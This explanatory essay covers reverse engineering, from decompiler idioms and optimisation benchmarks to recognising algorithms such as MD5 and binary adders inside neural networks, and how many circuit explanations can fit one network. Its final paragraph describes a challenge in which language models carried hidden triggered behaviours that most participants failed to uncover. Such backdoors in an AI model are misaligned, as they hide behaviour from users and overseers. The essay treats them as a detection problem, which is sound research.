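For x = 1987, this gives 7 + 48 = 55. The character codes for the digits 0 to 9 run from 48 to 57, so 55 is the code for the character "7". An analyst who knows this can name the function `last_digit`. The decompiler has less information, since 48 could be an ordinary number.

The programmer may have written something else, such as `x - x / 10 * 10 + 48`, which a compiler can turn into the same instructions. The decompiler can't recover which version was in the source, but an analyst doesn't need to know that to understand what the function does.

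Decompilers don't always reverse an idiom, and tidy output can be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a function that checks five signed numbers in turn and returns the position of the first that isn't positive. The decompiler Ghidra rendered the last check as `(0 < e) + 4`, which is correct but leaves the reader to work out that it means 5 if e is positive and 4 otherwise. Another decompiler, Angr, produced a neat chain of conditions but treated the inputs as unsigned, so −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 and passes a test it should fail.

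### What analysts look for

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, 2019) watched 16 reverse engineers to find out which clues people use. Each had at least three years' experience and demonstrated how they had analysed a program they had recently worked on.

The participants started with an overview, usually by listing the program's strings (pieces of text) and API calls (requests to libraries or the operating system). They then scanned the parts that looked promising. When they had a specific question, they ran experiments or read a few lines closely, and used the answer to decide what to scan next. None of them read more than 50 lines one by one during the sessions.

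While scanning, they looked for beacons, recognisable patterns that suggest what code does:

| Beacon | Participants who used it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| API calls | 15 |
| Strings | 15 |
| Control-flow structures, such as a comparison with a list of values | 13 |
| Constants | 11 |
| Variable names | 11 |
| Instructions chosen by the compiler | 8 |

One participant was reading a function line by line when he noticed that it filled a list with the values 0 to 51. He concluded that the list represented a deck of cards and stopped reading. Another knew which instructions compilers put at the start of a function to save register values, so he could skip them. Seven searched the web for constants or strings that looked unique to an algorithm.

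One participant thought a piece of malware used the encryption method Blowfish. He downloaded a public version of Blowfish, compared its structure with the malware's, and ran both programs on a file of zeros to see whether the malware used a modified version of the algorithm. This is a sound way to use a catalogue, because he treated the match as a hypothesis and tested it.

Optimisation does little to produce the most popular beacons, strings and API calls, which survive because the program needs them to communicate with users and the operating system. Control-flow structures and the compiler's choice of instructions are better evidence that regular compiler output helps people. However, the participants had already analysed the programs they demonstrated, so the study is more informative about which beacons they used than about how often beacons misled them.

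Neel Nanda gives similar advice in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, his notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer. Yona looks for motifs, unusual patterns that occur only in certain contexts. For example, if code that handles images calls a block with many multiplications of floating-point numbers (numbers with fractional parts), the block very likely decompresses an image. The call alone would be weak evidence, but such multiplications are rare elsewhere in ordinary software.

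How much a motif reveals depends on how rare it is, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds after = odds before × P(motif | decompression) / P(motif | other code)

Suppose one in ten of the blocks called by image-handling code does decompression. If 90 per cent of decompression blocks and 2 per cent of other blocks have the motif, finding it raises the odds of decompression from 1 to 9 to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. In scientific software, half of the other blocks might also multiply fractions, which would make the probability only 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why an analyst has to adjust a list of motifs before using it on another kind of program.

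According to Nanda's notes, beginners tend to track every register, while experts make educated guesses about what the programmer intended and examine only the details that matter. Yona recommends thinking in C where possible, because the compiler and operating system add a lot of irrelevant complexity. This is one expert's view, but it fits what Votipka and colleagues saw.

### Experiments with people and language models

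*RE-mind* (2022) compared the strategies of 39 novices and 33 experts by recording them as they read assembly code from two unfamiliar binaries. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how much language models help people analyse programs. Its 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs in IDA, a reverse engineering tool, with a language model available for one of the two, chosen at random.

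Novices who used the models gained understanding about 98 per cent faster and matched the experts, who benefited little. Participants also assessed functions containing known algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast with the models. The models were less reliable on large or novel code and sometimes produced false reports of security flaws.

These results suggest that analysts save time when they quickly identify a known algorithm. They don't show how much easier a familiar algorithm is to understand than an unfamiliar one of the same size, because the experiment varied the help people received. The experiment also didn't give people the same program at different optimisation levels, which would be the most direct way to measure how much harder optimisation makes a program for people to read.

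In *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine language models working on their own in IDA. One combines TEA with two standard data encodings, and the other uses the encryption standard AES. The researchers scored each explanation on seven points. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 performed at the level of the best human group on both programs, in that the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than one point.

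Human analysts followed the program's structure and often returned to functions they had already read, while the strongest models jumped around, collected a lot of code and rarely went back. When Doria and colleagues gave the models source code instead of decompiled code, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) improved substantially, but the researchers detected no significant change in the leading proprietary ones. The loss of source-level clues may therefore have had little effect on the proprietary models' performance on these tasks, though both programs were small.

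Large programs are harder to analyse because they may not fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real binaries and found that between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent, depending on the group, were too long for a million-token window even after decompilation. Disassembled code took up about twice as much space. A decompiler recognises idioms and combines instructions, so it also lets a model read more of a program at once.

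### How much optimisation costs a decompiler

Several benchmarks compare code decompiled from unoptimised programs (-O0) with code decompiled from highly optimised ones (-O3). In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) took 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. They decompiled each function, recompiled the result and put it back into the original program. They then ran the program on stored inputs and checked whether every branch went the same way as often as before.

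Two other benchmarks, *SK2Decompile* (2025) and *Decompile-Bench* (2025), report re-executability, the share of decompiled functions that compile and then pass tests. The table includes their results for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

| Decompiler | Benchmark | Measure | -O0 | -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | *DecompileBench* | Compiles again | 71% | 51% |
| Hex-Rays | *DecompileBench* | Same branches taken | 52% | 36% |
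| Ghidra | *DecompileBench* | Same branches taken | 37% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, revising Hex-Rays output | *DecompileBench* | Same branches taken | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | *SK2Decompile* | Re-executability | 67% | 50% |
| LLM4Decompile | *SK2Decompile* | Re-executability | 67% | 28% |
| Idioms | *SK2Decompile* | Re-executability | 71% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | *Decompile-Bench* | Re-executability | 22% | 10% |

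Every decompiler in the table does worse on optimised code, but some drop far more than others. GPT-5-mini, LLM4Decompile and Idioms score within four percentage points of one another at -O0, yet at -O3 GPT-5-mini succeeds more than four times as often as Idioms. The difficulty therefore depends on the tool as well as on what the compiler removed. With Hex-Rays, nearly half of the functions already fail the branch test at -O0 and optimisation adds another 16 percentage points, so most of the failures occur even without optimisation.

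The decline is also uneven. LLM4Decompile's score falls from 67 to 37 per cent at -O1, the lowest level of optimisation, and then by only nine more points up to -O3. GPT-5-mini's score hardly changes between -O2 and -O3. One reason may be that -O3 adds only a few optimisations to those in -O2, so some functions compile to identical code, as *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis* (2025) points out.

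*Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) reports that the share of decompiled programs that could be recompiled fell from 15.3 per cent at -O0 to 12.6 per cent at -O3. The trend was not statistically significant, and it rested on only four settings.

Liu and colleagues found that -O3 produced the least readable decompiled code but the best match with the original program's behaviour. They compiled 240 small functions in various ways into 640 binaries, and let a language model repair the decompiled code for up to 50 rounds before running it. The model may have had less code to repair in optimised functions, which could explain why the result differs from that of Gao, Cui and colleagues. Even the best combination of decompiler and language model reproduced the original behaviour at least partly in only 22.3 per cent of cases, and printed exactly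 the same output in 1.2 per cent.

All these figures are indirect measures of how well a person can understand the code. As *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) explains, decompiled code that can be recompiled is useful for testing and patching. But an analyst can often follow a function with a type error, and may be misled by one that compiles. Liu and colleagues did score readability, but they used language models to do it.

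### Finding the same function again

Decompilers try to reconstruct what the compiler removed. Binary similarity tools have an easier task, because they only need to detect whether two pieces of machine code came from the same source function. Analysts use these tools to check, for example, whether a router contains a library function with a known security flaw.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, tested nine such tools on binaries without names or other debugging information. Given a function compiled at one optimisation level, each tool had to find the version compiled at another level among 10,000 candidates. The researchers measured Recall@1, the percentage of searches in which the right function came first:

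| Tool | Different optimisation levels, no inlining | Different optimisation levels, with inlining | Different compilers, with inlining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeJina, which compares decompiled code | 95.8 | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| HermesSim, which compares graphs of how values depend on each other | 94.6 | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| CLAP, which compares assembly code | 83.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Asm2Vec, an older tool that compares assembly code | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

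The results from the two best tools show that optimised code is regular enough to catalogue even without its names. But this regularity is easy to miss, since Asm2Vec almost never found the right function in the same data.

Lost function boundaries do more damage. DeJina almost always ranked the right function among its top ten candidates. When it failed on the inlined binaries, the compiler had inlined different routines into the two versions of the function in 83.6 per cent of cases, compared with 32.8 per cent of all searches. None of its failures involved functions with identical inlining. In those failures, routines that appeared in only one version made up an average of 78 per cent of a function's size. Shi, Chen and colleagues also examined 47 failures that DeJina and HermesSim shared on a harder test, and attributed 42 to inlining.

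Optimisation can remove differences between binaries, because compilers tend to rewrite equivalent code into one form. *ReGraph* (2025) takes programs compiled for different processors, with and without optimisation, translates them into an intermediate representation and optimises them all again in the same way. This raised the similarity scores of matching functions by an average of 74 per cent. The higher scores help analysts only if functions that do different things don't also become more alike.

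### When the compiler is unknown

Analysts often don't know which compiler or optimisation level produced a binary. How much this matters depends on the kind of clue:

| Clue | What it depends on | With an unfamiliar compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Byte signature | Library version, compiler and settings | Usually fails |
| Idiom rule | The operation and the available instructions | Works if the compiler uses a known trick |
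| Constant | The algorithm | Usually survives, sometimes in another form |
| String or API call | The program's users and operating system | Usually survives unless someone has hidden it |

The division idiom is a favourable case because several compilers use the same published rule. Where their output is identical, the analyst doesn't need to know which compiler produced it. But the compiler still affects how well existing decompilers work. Liu and colleagues found that decompiled code from Clang binaries was less readable than code from GCC binaries, but reproduced the original behaviour 2.6 times as often.

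A decompiler without a rule for an idiom may produce code that is hard to repair. Liu and colleagues give the example of the patterns that 64-bit ARM programs use to refer to addresses. When a decompiler lost the information in these patterns, none of the language models could restore it.

The success of similarity tools across compilers doesn't show how well they would work on code from a new compiler. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested the tools on programs outside their training data, but compiled the training and test programs with the same set of compilers. A fairer test would leave one compiler out of training and then test the tools on code it produced.

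CLAP, which was trained on binaries that differed only in compiler and optimisation level, found the right function in 81.6 per cent of searches across compilers when inlining was off, but in only 25.4 per cent when one version was for 32-bit processors and the other for 64-bit ones. HermesSim, whose graphs depend less on register names and ways of addressing memory, scored 97.7 per cent on that test. A catalogue of how values depend on each other may therefore transfer to an unfamiliar compiler better than a catalogue of instructions.

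The hardest case in Nanda's notes is a binary from a router, where the analyst may recognise neither the processor nor the operating system. Analysts can't apply signatures or idiom rules until they know how to divide the bytes into instructions. Yona reasons that any such program must have loops, move data to and from memory and refer to registers, and that its instructions may have a few typical lengths. Analysts can look for repeated byte patterns that fit these expectations, then use the first instructions they identify to work out others.

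## Recognising a known algorithm in an unfamiliar program

In 2024, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen imagined explorers who find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and have to work out what algorithm it is running. They can watch its memory, where values change in complicated but orderly ways, but they can't use its screen or keyboard or read its code. Their task is harder than analysing a binary from an unknown router, because they can't assume that people designed the processor.

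### The alien computer

Suppose the program uses a hash table, a common way to store records so that a program can find them quickly. To store a phone number under a name, the program uses a formula, the hash function, to turn the name into a slot number, say slot 5 in a table of 8. To find the phone number later, it applies the formula to the name again and goes straight to slot 5. Two names sometimes get the same slot, which is called a collision, so the program needs a rule for where to put the second record. When the table gets too full, the program usually moves everything to a larger one.

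A hash table looks close to random in memory. Which records collide depends on the data, and the table may occupy a different part of memory each time the program runs. In some languages, including Python, the same name can also get a different slot on each run. Someone who knows hash tables can still look for specific signs, such as collisions and sudden moves to a larger table. Without that knowledge, they could study correlations in the memory for years and not guess that the scattering is part of the design.

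Benson-Tilsen advises that person to leave the memory alone and program an ordinary computer to do something useful, such as help run a large business. Sooner or later, they will want to avoid repeating a slow calculation on a list full of duplicates, and will need a quick way to check whether an item has come up before. They may then invent the hash table themselves and recognise it in the alien machine. The example is an analogy for studying the mind, which Benson-Tilsen thinks people should do by investigating their own thinking rather than by looking for patterns in brain data.

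This advice assumes that aliens and people who face the same problems settle on the same structures. They would have to do so when multiplying two-by-two matrices with as few multiplications as possible, but they could easily choose different structures for three-by-three matrices. Benson-Tilsen also notes that someone who gets a useful program from an automated search, such as gradient descent, may have a program that contains a hash table without knowing what a hash table is.

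Dmitry Vaintrob replies in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* that physics is extremely alien and people have already decoded it, mostly by measuring, calculating and revising. His example is quantum mechanics, which physicists developed without needing the right concept at the start. After Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts, they spent 25 years assembling rules for which orbits an electron could occupy. The rules roughly matched the experiments, although everyone admitted that they made no sense. Werner Heisenberg then arranged numbers from this theory in a matrix and found a more unified explanation.

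Commenters under the post object that physics is unusually easy, because data are almost unlimited and theories are easy to check. One reply is that neural networks are even better in both respects. Researchers can run a network on any input and read or change every number in it. The history of physics is good evidence that people can decode a structure they have never seen. But the decoding took many physicists several decades, and an analyst usually has one program and much less time.

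### A hash function inside a neural network

The trading firm Jane Street set a real version of this problem in February 2025, when it published a neural network with all its weights and asked people to find out what it did. (*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later write-up, gives the date as February 2026, but Jane Street's own account gives February 2025.) The network had 2,721 layers, accepted up to 55 characters of text and returned 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's hint was to start with the last two layers.

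Jane Street's account follows a university student named Alex, who noticed that all the weights were whole numbers. Training would hardly ever produce such weights, so he concluded that someone had designed the network by hand. He then worked out that the last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and a target x, they calculate

max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1)

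This is 1 if v = x and 0 for every other whole number. For example, if v is 2 more than x, it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The final layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 numbers match.

Alex first tried to solve the puzzle without working out how the network turned text into those 16 numbers. He merged neurons that only passed on a value or duplicated another neuron, which reduced the problem from about 2 million neurons to 75,000. He then gave the reduced problem to software that searches for inputs satisfying a set of constraints. After more simplification and a day of computing, 20,000 variables remained and the software got no further.

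He then considered what a puzzle designer would put in a network to stop people from working backwards. A cryptographic hash function was a natural choice, because it is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks, and when he asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks, nearly all seemed to. He ran several hash functions on the same text, and only the output of MD5, an algorithm used to fingerprint files, matched the second-to-last layer.

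The 32 blocks were weak evidence for MD5, since MD5 has 64 steps and another solver counted 64 repeated sections. Matching the known outputs was much stronger evidence, because an MD5 output has 128 bits and a different function would almost never produce the same ones. The other solver had assumed the algorithm was a deliberately weak one invented for the puzzle, and spent about five days trying to break it before recognising MD5.

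Recognising MD5 let Alex replace thousands of layers with a standard program and read the target hash from the network's weights. He still had to guess the input, because nobody knows a practical way to calculate it from an MD5 hash. Hints in the puzzle suggested two English words. Pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words didn't work, but a longer list gave him the answer, "bitter lesson". The later write-up reports a running time of about 1.2 seconds, but its search tries the answer first, so that time doesn't reflect how hard the puzzle was.

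Recognising the algorithm as MD5 was not enough to predict the network's behaviour fully, because its results differed from MD5's for inputs of more than 32 characters. MD5 includes the length of the text in bits, split into bytes that can each hold a number up to 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which is 128 + 1 × 256, so the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex found the mistake by matching groups of neurons to the variables in an ordinary MD5 program and looking for the first place where they disagreed. Jane Street had not put the mistake there on purpose, and the network's designer had missed it.

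The puzzle is good evidence that recognising a known algorithm can save an analyst a lot of work. It is not evidence that optimisation produces familiar algorithms, because a person chose MD5 and built it into the weights. Alex's best idea also came from thinking about the designer's intentions, but a trained network has no designer who chose its algorithm.

### A trained network that avoided logic gates

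*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network that learned a method for adding two eight-digit binary numbers and dropping any overflow beyond eight digits. For example, 75 + 214 is 289, and dropping the ninth binary digit, which is worth 256, leaves 33.

The analyst expected the network to imitate the adder in a processor, in which logic gates add one pair of digits at a time and pass any carry to the next pair. They had designed a new activation function for the first layer that let a single neuron act as any two-input logic gate. The final network had three layers and only 422 adjustable numbers.

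The network added the two binary numbers without carrying. In its first layer, the weights doubled from each digit to the next, and matching digits of the two numbers had equal weights. A neuron with these weights adds the numbers in one step, producing a quantity proportional to their sum. Electronics engineers call this arrangement a digital-to-analogue converter, which audio equipment uses to turn stored numbers into voltages. The activation function then turned the sum into waves of various periods, and the later layers combined these waves and pushed the results towards −1 or 1, which represented 0 and 1.

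The method works because every binary digit follows a regular cycle as a number grows. The digit is 0 in the first half of its cycle and 1 in the second half:

| Value of the digit | Length of its cycle | Remainder of 289 | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 64 | 33 | 1 |
| 128 | 256 | 33 | 0 |

The four digits left out of the table are also 0, so the result is 32 + 1 = 33. Overflow needs no special handling, because every cycle length divides 256 exactly.

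Both parts of this method were already known, but the analyst had been looking for a different mechanism. Dropping the overflow makes the task addition modulo 256, so someone who knew that networks use waves to add modulo 113 would have had a reason to look for them here. For one digit, the network approximated a wave it lacked by adding three others, and the analyst couldn't tell whether this was a coincidence.

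The result may depend heavily on the activation function, which looks like one cycle of a flattened wave. The analyst also rounded many weights to simple values during training, which made the doubling pattern visible. Networks with more ordinary neurons might add numbers in a different way that might be harder to interpret.

### Turning trained networks into code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated the whole process. Their method, MIPS (unrelated to the processors of that name), trains a recurrent network and tries to convert it into a short Python program. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, h, as its memory from one input to the next. MIPS has four steps:

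1. Look for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. Use symmetries to simplify the weights. In some of these networks, for example, one can store Ah in place of h for any invertible matrix A.
3. Look for whole numbers or binary digits in the memory. If one entry takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values probably stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
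4. Search for short formulas that describe how these numbers change, and write them as code.

Whether anyone would recognise the result can depend on the second step, simplification. One network had learned to add the last five numbers it had read. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`, but with it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

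For adding binary numbers, MIPS found the carrying method that the other analyst had expected and not found:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next two digits, b is the carry and a is the digit of the answer. The symbol ^ means exclusive or, so a is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1. The recurrent network received one pair of digits at a time and had to store the carry, while the 422-parameter network received all the digits at once. This difference probably explains why training produced two different familiar algorithms for binary addition.

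Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a perfect program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of those that MIPS solved. MIPS's success depended heavily on the kind of formula a task called for:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as a running total | 18 | 17 |
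| Logical, such as exclusive or | 15 | 10 |
| Other, such as the largest number so far | 27 | 5 |
| None that MIPS was expected to find | 2 | 0 |

Both main types of failure occurred because the network's memory did not separate cleanly into whole numbers or binary digits. In some networks it nearly did, but noise put a few wrong values in the table from which MIPS worked out its formulas. Michaud and colleagues write that a person looking at such a table could still see the rule. Other networks used continuous quantities, for example to keep track of which number had appeared most often. MIPS could not represent these quantities, so its failure doesn't show that a person couldn't understand the networks.

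### When several explanations fit

An algorithm that matches a program perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or for two inputs. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. When they listed the logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could stand for, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

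One neuron can have two interpretations. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, the activation can be 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who counts only 2 will call it an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used interchange interventions, which involve running the network on one input, replacing some neurons' activations with those from another input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two different algorithms for exclusive or, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways to map the two algorithms onto the neurons.

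The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. The number fell as networks had to learn more logic functions at once, up to about four functions, which fits the idea that more tasks leave fewer possible solutions.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The networks were also tiny and had more neurons than they needed. But the dispute over group multiplication shows that researchers can disagree about the algorithm itself, even after careful tests on similar networks.

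Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for similar disagreement in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences about people such as Mary and John. Software for finding circuits leaves many choices to the analyst, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score the result. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and turned each circuit into a short standard statement about where the behaviour came from and how widely it was spread. The statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. According to the most common statement, the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and according to the second most common, it came mainly from late layers.

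The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Some of this low overlap was unavoidable, since the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they pointed to, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed. The result covers one model and one task, but it means an analyst who matches a circuit to a known algorithm should check whether other reasonable settings produce the same circuit.

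Such disagreement doesn't always mean that several explanations are equally good. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that some of the variation between circuits may be noise, which more data or better methods could reduce. Noise doesn't explain the ambiguity in the exclusive-or network, because Méloux and colleagues had checked every circuit.

### Testing a match

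The most useful test inputs are those for which the likely candidate algorithms give different outputs. In Jane Street's puzzle, almost any text could distinguish MD5 from other hash functions, but only long texts could reveal that the network computed MD5 incorrectly. New inputs should therefore differ in kind from the ones that suggested the match. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations seemed accurate on the data used to find them but failed on other data.

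If two algorithms always give the same answers, the analyst has to change the network's internal values to tell which one it uses. In binary addition, for example, if a network uses the carrying method, changing its stored carry should change the next digit of the answer. A network that adds everything in one step should have no stored carry to change. The analyst should write down the predicted effect before making the change.

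Passing such tests isn't always enough, as the two exclusive-or algorithms showed. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. If changing the supposedly irrelevant neurons affects the task, the match is incomplete or wrong. Choosing the smallest circuit is a weaker safeguard, and in their experiments it still left more than one explanation.

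Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program extracted from their binary adder network correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof applies only to the extracted program, so the original network could still fail on inputs much longer than those tested.

Anyone who claims that a network uses a particular textbook algorithm has to rule out the alternatives. This is unnecessary if the goal is only to predict the network's mistakes, because any explanation that predicts them reliably is enough.

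### The networks nobody explained

People mostly publish cases in which they understood the network, and this makes familiar algorithms seem more common than they are. Suppose 40 of 100 networks contain a familiar algorithm, and analysts explain 30 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60. If they publish only their successes, 30 of the 36 published cases, or 83 per cent, will contain a familiar algorithm, compared with 40 per cent of all the networks. Some bias of this kind is likely whenever familiar structures are easier to recognise.

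The choice of networks adds to the problem. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are small networks trained on tasks such as finding the largest number in a list or counting the distinct symbols in a sequence. They are good for practice, but the organisers know the task and tell the solvers what it is. Michaud and colleagues reported both failures and successes, which makes their results more informative than a collection of solved puzzles. But they discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so their success rate of 32 out of 62 applies only to networks that had already found a correct solution.

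A later Jane Street challenge is a rare public record of people failing to work out a model's hidden behaviour. In February 2026, the firm gave people access to three language models with hidden behaviours and asked them to find the inputs that triggered them. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a warm-up model and three fully solved the first of the three main models. Nobody fully identified the hidden behaviour of the other two. The designers of the warm-up model had meant it to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi.
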